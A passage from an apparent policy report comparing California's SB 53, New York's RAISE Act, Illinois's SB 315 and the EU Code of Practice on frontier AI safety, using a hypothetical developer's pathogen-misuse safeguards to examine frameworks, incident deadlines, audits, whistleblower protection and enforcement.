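If the customer releases the pathogen and people die, the catastrophic harm clause applies, and Larch has 15 days from discovering what happened to report it. The clause is less clear about smaller attacks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, so an attack that injures 20 people may or may not count as such a risk "materialising". A careful company would report the attack, but one that wanted to stay silent could argue that it didn't have to.

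When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency. This duty applies only to events that already meet one of the four clauses. LawAI concludes that, except in cases of deception, some harm will probably have to have occurred already, with more to come. Larch would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone about a customer who seemed close to success but had not yet hurt anybody.

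The office must review the reports developers file, and members of the public can file their own. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly account with anonymised and aggregated information. It may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which developers can then choose to follow instead.

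### Who inside the company may speak up

An outsider would struggle to know whether Larch had skipped a test, so the law depends heavily on employees. California's general whistleblower statute already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its published framework, so the statute now also protects a Larch employee in any department who has reasonable cause to believe that the company skipped a promised test and reports it.

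The law also protects a smaller group of employees who report dangers that don't involve a legal violation. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The Larch tester who thinks the company's filter is too weak for its pathogen problem would be protected. A billing engineer with the same concern would not be, unless the weak filter also violated the framework. LawAI expects that courts will have to decide who counts as a covered employee.

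Earlier drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, and Newsom's working group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the removal of these protections to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and test for dangerous abilities, so some of the people most likely to find a weak safeguard have no protection under SB 53 if they report it.

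SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger, and LawAI reads the provision as protecting concerns raised before anyone is hurt. Winshell also reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the text does not support this. Three of the four clauses that define a critical safety incident require prior injury, but the provision on reporting a danger does not. However, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is hard to show for a kind of attack that has never happened.

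Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. Every quarter, they must share these reports with their officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so most of the deterrent comes from the employee's lawsuit.

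### The penalty

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act does not specify how to count a violation that continues over time. If a developer's framework requires a filter and the developer leaves it off for a month, that could be one violation or thirty.

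Some secondary accounts give a higher figure. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, mentions fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. That was the maximum in an earlier version of the bill, and the committee's analysis lists the cut to $1 million among the last amendments. The enacted text sets no higher maximum for repeat offenders.

### How good must the safeguard be?

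The only standard of quality SB 53 mentions is due care, which appears in its findings, as it does in New York's law. Findings explain a law's purpose but create no duty. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with a set of principles for governing AI and concluded that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

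That criticism is a little too harsh, since a developer must also act on its stated intentions and publish summaries of its test results. But it is accurate about the safeguard itself. Larch has to say what its classifier is for and keep it running, but its compliance does not depend on whether the classifier stops a determined attacker. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that, with no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that was campaigning against a federal copy of the law, but it could quote Newsom's own statement that the bill "does a little, not enough."

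His administration has since proposed to fill much of this gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommends independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. Under such a system, Larch would have to take the state's biological threshold into account when choosing its own.

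Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed without one in 2027 would bind developers from January 2028.

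## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Legislators in both states copied SB 53's main definitions almost word for word, so "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" mean the same thing in all three states. A developer that complies with SB 53 has already done most of what the other two laws require. New York added an office that can write rules, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. Both additions are relevant to misuse safeguards, but neither state sets a minimum standard for those safeguards.

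### What New York changed

Many descriptions of New York's RAISE Act cover a version that has since been replaced. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the legislature's bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The replacement she signed on 27 March 2026 does not require a yearly audit, although older accounts such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mention one.

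The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten subjects. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks identical, but that is true only of the subjects.

Larch, the hypothetical company whose model helps with a pathogen, might write that it applies safeguards in proportion to risk. That sentence arguably describes an approach, so it might be enough in California. But it contains no detail, so New York's attorney general could argue that Larch has not published a compliant framework. Detail also gives the state more to enforce, because Larch must follow whatever it publishes. However, a company can describe a cheap filter in great detail, and New York's wording does not prevent that.

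New York's act also differs from California's in smaller ways. Large developers need the state's agreement to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months, whereas in California they only have to notify the state. The act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and it exempts research at the state's accredited universities. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on general employment law.

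### The 72-hour deadline

New York requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose a hospital treats 60 people for a severe and unusual infection. On a Monday morning, a Larch reviewer matches the infection to advice that the model gave a customer. Larch's lawyers then spend a week deciding whether the model materially contributed. If the reviewer's discovery was enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due on Thursday morning. But New York's act gives two starting points for the 72 hours, joined by "or", so Larch could claim that the period began when its lawyers reached their conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours but counts only from the reasonable belief, so Larch could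 not make that argument there. A company that sells its model nationwide would have to meet the Illinois deadline anyway.

The faster deadline applies to the same narrow class of events as California's, so none of the three states makes Larch report a customer who gets dangerous help but hurts nobody. Like California, New York and Illinois reserve their main civil penalties for large developers.

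### New York's new office

Existing agencies administer SB 53 in California, while New York created a new office for its law, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul had proposed the office early in 2026 as a central body for digital safety in general, according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026).

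Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names and offices, three contacts, and its main owners, which for a privately held company are those with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Under SB 53, outsiders cannot always tell which companies have to comply, and the list will partly solve that problem.

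After a hearing, DIGIT can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for filing false information. A full year of refusing to file would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions, though operating without a current statement is also illegal.

The act also charges large developers for all of the office's direct and indirect running costs. It divides these among them in "pro rata shares", but doesn't cap the total or define how to calculate each share. SB 53 has no such charge.

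DIGIT's most important power is to adopt any regulations needed to implement the act. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements if it decides that more information would help safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text gives three non-exhaustive examples: information about what happened after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office.

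The office can also accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this route must tell DIGIT and send it a copy of each federal report. Breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking New York's law. If the federal standard weakens, DIGIT must withdraw its approval. This option covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish a framework.

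New York lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a broader category than SB 53's list of recipients. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for such reports. California could then learn about an incident within days of Larch reporting it to New York, without waiting for its own 15-day deadline. This would depend on DIGIT, which can choose what it shares.

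### Who will run it

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement begins. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to file.

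A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, a separate team to enforce the act. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), she chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and hiring was under way. James's office had already publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, which may make up a little for the act's lack of a whistleblower section.

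Hochul also launched a state testing centre on the day the portal opened. It will do "independent" testing of frontier systems and train safety experts, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing and is based at Binghamton University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its researchers will examine, among other questions, whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results. That comes close to testing whether misuse safeguards work. However, the RAISE Act doesn't give anyone the right to test a developer's models, so the centre will have to rely on either the companies' cooperation or the access that any customer has.

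Press reports up to 18 November describe staff, a portal and the centre, but no proposed rule on what a framework must contain.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act sets no later date for incident reports or transparency reports, so these also begin in 2027.

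The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit to cover the developer's compliance with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

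The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. In return, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor's signed report must set out:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material departures, the reasons for them and recommendations;
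- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact it on the usual grounds, such as trade secrets, so the people who enforce the law may know less about a problem than the auditor does.

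Suppose Larch's framework promises a classifier on every biology request, and Larch switches it off for a month to cut costs. A competent auditor should notice, and Larch would have to publish the finding unless it had grounds for redaction. But if the framework sets a threshold so high that Larch's model needs no classifier, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The act does not require the auditor to try to bypass the classifier or to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

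Illinois also protects more employees than California does. A Larch billing engineer who thinks the filter is too weak is protected in California only if the filter also violates the framework. Illinois's general whistleblower statute already covers any employee who tells the government, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health. SB 315 adds protection for good-faith reports that a developer has violated the act. The largest developers may have few employees in Illinois, so the practical effect is probably small.

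Illinois gives federal standards a broader role than New York does, but its conditions are harder to meet. A developer that meets an approved federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, including its audit requirement. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The agency "shall" designate at least one such standard, but it cannot do so if none exists.

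The operative sections of the Illinois act give the agency no general power to make rules. The agency decides what goes into the disclosure statement and charges large developers for its costs, as DIGIT does. Only the legislature can change what a framework must contain. The act also bars cities such as Chicago from regulating frontier models.

### The three laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
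|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, except university research | Same as California |
| What large developers must publish | Framework, transparency reports | Framework described "in detail", transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports with machine-readable summaries, redacted audit report |
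| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, and DIGIT for registration and fees | Attorney general, and the emergency agency for registration and fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
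| Rulemaking power | Only to accept federal incident-reporting rules | General, including new reporting and publication duties | No general power |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about how much these laws differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth, because the requirements do not conflict and a company can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. A company could avoid the laws only by giving up a large market, since Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of US AI business, according to Dougherty (2026).

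### What the additions could do for misuse safeguards

DIGIT could write a rule defining what "in detail" means for safeguards. Larch might then have to state which models and customers its classifier covers, who is exempt, how quickly staff review flagged accounts, and how many attacks got through in testing. Companies can produce such figures, as Anthropic's researchers did when they published the number of serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts for several classifier designs.

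These disclosures would make it harder to hide a weak safeguard behind vague wording and would let outsiders compare companies. For a fair comparison, the rule would also have to specify the testing method, because a company that hired weak attackers to test its safeguards would report a better figure. Some details would help real attackers, and developers may redact published documents for public safety, so DIGIT might want the full versions. The act mentions sending frameworks to the office as a possible rule, but its explicit exemption from public records requests covers only incident reports and internal-use assessments. Companies would probably resist handing over full frameworks without similar protection.

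DIGIT might also be able to require reports of near misses, such as a customer who got past the classifier but hurt nobody. It could not widen the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could argue that a separate report on blocked or failed attempts is a new reporting requirement that helps safety. A developer could reply that the legislature chose the narrow definition deliberately. A court might accept either argument, so DIGIT may prefer to start with a requirement that is easier to defend.

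DIGIT is much less likely to be able to order a company to install a better classifier, because its extra power covers reporting and publication, and the underlying duty is for companies to describe their safeguards and do what they described. Hochul has said the state could also look into an AI "kill switch", but requiring one would probably take new legislation.

The New York and Illinois additions may also strengthen each other. Larch would probably publish one framework for the whole country, so an Illinois auditor would also check the details that New York requires. If the published audit showed that Larch had broken a promise in its framework, the attorneys general of New York and California could each sue under their own state's law. The audits do not begin until 2028, so until then officials will depend mainly on employees, journalists and the companies themselves to learn whether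 a developer's safeguards match its framework.

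## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

A developer's duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws depend largely on what it promises in its own safety framework. European law depends much less on such promises. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to do so. The Code is voluntary, but its safety chapter goes further than any of the state laws on how to test a model, when to hold it back and what to tell the regulator. The Code still lets the company make the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these developers' duties until 2 August 2026.

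### A binding duty and a voluntary Code

The binding duty is in Article 55 of the Act. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, developers must test their models, including by attacking them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as serious harm to public health or security. The definition contains no casualty figure, whereas a catastrophic risk under SB 53 must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

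The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is a tenth of the American threshold. The rival in the earlier example, which used 9 × 10^25 operations to build a model as helpful with pathogens as Larch's, has no obligations under SB 53 but would be covered in Europe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act has no revenue test like the $500 million one in the state laws, and a developer's nationality does not matter if the developer sells in the EU.

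Larch could comply with California's law with a framework whose biological threshold was so high that its new model needed no safeguards. In Europe, the Commission could accept that Larch had followed the same framework and still find that it had failed to mitigate the risk that a customer would use the model to make a weapon. This duty resembles the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required, although a regulator rather than a court would apply it first. Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

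The Code is meant to provide that answer. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. A company can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance".

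A company that follows the Code can still face enforcement. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing the Code also does not make it law. If a signatory broke a commitment, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act before fining it, though the broken commitment would be useful evidence.

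### The framework and the risks it has to cover

A signatory must first write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before releasing that model. The framework sets out risk tiers, similar to the capability thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must also use the framework to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Such a forecast, which SB 53 does not require, would give a regulator some warning that a more dangerous model was coming.

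The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must do this assessment sooner if something, such as a near miss, casts doubt on either answer.

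The company then identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It must consider a wide range of harms, from major accidents to damage to democracy, but it always has to assess four:

- **CBRN weapons:** enabling attacks or accidents, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
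- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The first two concern deliberate misuse and cover more of it than SB 53 does. The Code's cyber category is based on how much the model helps people who mean harm, so it includes a criminal who directs a model step by step in an attack on hospitals, whom SB 53 leaves out. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Larch's would presumably include one in which a person with basic laboratory training asks the model why a step failed.

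### Testing and estimating the risk

For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues' examples include attacks on the model by specialist testers and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

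The Code's testing rules address the risk that poor tests will make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, a careless tester may conclude that it does not know the answer. A signatory must therefore give its testers, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's scenarios could. They should also have enough time, which Samwald and colleagues suggest is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. SB 53 has no comparable rules.

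The rules for the final estimate are much looser. A company may give a numerical probability and an amount of damage, call the risk "moderate", or place it in a grid as unlikely but high-impact. Two companies with identical test results could choose different labels without either making an obvious mistake.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if they are. If they are not, it must make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting sales, or withdrawing a model already on the market, and then repeat the assessment. None of the state laws contains this rule, though New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in June 2025 and later dropped it.

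The Code does not define "acceptable" and lets the company choose its own criteria, within some limits. For the four risks it must always assess, the company has to use tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

Larch's framework with the very high biological threshold would meet those formal limits. But Larch would also need a safety margin in case its tests had missed some ability or an attacker got round its safeguards. It would have to justify in writing how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and it would find that justification hard to write after what its own testers had found. The AI Office would receive the justification and could reject it.

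The Code requires only that the safety margin be "appropriate". A company that wants to launch will tend to find its margin adequate, and the people who decide work for the company. The Code tries to limit this by requiring clear responsibilities for risk. One recommended way to do this is to have risk monitored by a senior executive who has no role in research or product development.

### What makes a safeguard "appropriate"

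If the risk is unacceptable without safeguards, the company must add safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Samwald and colleagues mention jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. They define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. This definition is nearly circular, because it essentially requires safeguards to serve their purpose.

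The surrounding text makes the standard more useful. It allows a company to rely on best practice, meaning the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, or on the state of the art, which goes further. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The required level therefore rises as the industry improves. In early 2025, a rival might have argued that classifiers like Anthropic's were too expensive to count as normal practice, but that argument is much weaker now that they need far less computing power.

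The Code also lists examples of safeguards. Those most relevant to weapons are:

- filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually;
- holding back the weights from public download, at least initially.

A company need not adopt any of these, and the list gives no figure for how many attacks a filter may let through. The list mainly limits what a company could argue afterwards. If Larch released its model with no filter on biology requests, it could hardly claim it didn't know filters were an option. It would have to explain what it had done instead and why that was robust enough. It would also have to test its safeguards under attack, and the more its decision to release depended on them, the more thorough the tests would have to be.

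The safeguards must suit the way the company releases the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards. A developer that relies on filters to make a dangerous ability acceptable cannot easily justify publishing the weights. The Code does not forbid publishing them, but the developer would have to rely on a measure that still works after users download the model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

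One recital bears on the larger cost of safeguards, the loss of honest customers. It describes targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as part of advancing the state of the art. A developer could cite this to defend choosing a narrow filter over a near-total block like the one Anthropic first put on Fable 5, but the recital does not excuse a narrow filter that fails.

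The security commitments are more concrete than the safety ones. The company must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and capable criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, with no prior access to the company. The company has to plan for a hostile government only if it expects one to attack. The required measures include a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, strong encryption, background checks, and alerts when someone copies weights to an outside device. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

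### What the AI Office receives

By the time it releases the model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains much more than the transparency report that SB 53 requires. It includes:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all the test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it answered in each test;
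- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards on and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- every safeguard in place, and its limitations;
- reports from outside testers;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Under the Code, Larch could not leave the pathogen's name out of the report it sends to the AI Office, because only a national security law can justify removing anything from that copy. Under SB 53, the state receives the same redacted report as the public. The public sees less in Europe, where a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code relies mainly on the regulator to check companies, whereas California relies on outsiders to read what companies publish.

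The company does not need approval before it starts selling, so Larch could still release the model on the day it filed. A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version with the main justification. After release, it has to update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless little has changed.

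The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. These evaluators must not depend financially on the company, which looks hard to reconcile with a paid contract unless they have plenty of other income. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* came out of a workshop the AI Office held on who should qualify. After release, the company must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

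The Code allows two exemptions from the outside tests. Larch could go ahead without them if it searched early for qualified testers, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, though it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer can also skip the tests if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model released before July 2025 can serve as one even if it never went through the Code's process, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption is sensible for a weaker version of an existing product, but it would not help Larch, whose model can do something dangerous that older models could not.

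### When something goes wrong

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
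| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code requires a company to report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks and file a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

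These rules cover far more than the American ones, though they sometimes allow more time to report. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larch's weights and did nothing with them, Larch would have to tell the AI Office within five days but would not have to tell California. An attack that injured 20 people would clearly fall under the Code but would arguably fall outside SB 53. If an attack killed many people, the Code would allow ten days to report it, while New York would allow 72 hours.

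There is some doubt about whether a cybersecurity breach alone counts as a serious incident. The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company that had suffered a theft but no evident damage might therefore argue that it had nothing to report. A signatory would struggle to make this argument because it has committed to reporting such a theft within five days, but a company outside the Code could try.

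If a customer gets three weeks of dangerous advice but hurts nobody, the Code calls the event a near miss and sets no deadline for reporting it. If the near miss materially undermined Larch's case that the risk was acceptable, Larch would have to update its Model Report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would probably learn of a serious failure this way, but only if Larch judged it serious.

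### Who signed, and what signing is worth

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small firms whose models are unlikely to pose systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

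Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention forecasts, safety margins or six-monthly updates. But someone has to turn a duty to mitigate risk into specific measures, and Meta can still propose different ones. The Code was also awkward for Meta because it had published the weights of its Llama models, although Kaplan did not give that as a reason.

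Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. This makes little difference to misuse, which only the Safety and Security chapter deals with. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

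The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove their compliance another way. Signatories know which documents to prepare and which questions to expect. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added that companies that hadn't signed the Code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing.

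Signing also has drawbacks. A signatory hands over detailed evidence about its own models, and the Commission can judge it against its commitments. A company outside the Code discloses less at first, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, with little guidance on what would be enough. Signing adds fairly little work for a company that already runs classifiers, hires outside testers and publishes long system cards. A company that does none of this would face most of the same work even if it didn't sign, because Article 55 would still apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might become a minimum standard of practice that shapes what is expected of developers worldwide.

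### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The extra time applies to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, but not to Fable 5.

The EU had meanwhile amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the main changes. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change affects misuse safeguards, and the Omnibus did not postpone enforcement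 against developers of general-purpose models.

The Commission acts through the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can demand documents and information, access and test a model, and require a company to change what it does. If its own evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it.

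The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Larch, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

It used these powers for the first time on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent formal requests to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. His firm represents such developers in dealings with the AI Office, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

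Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release, all of which bear directly on misuse. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

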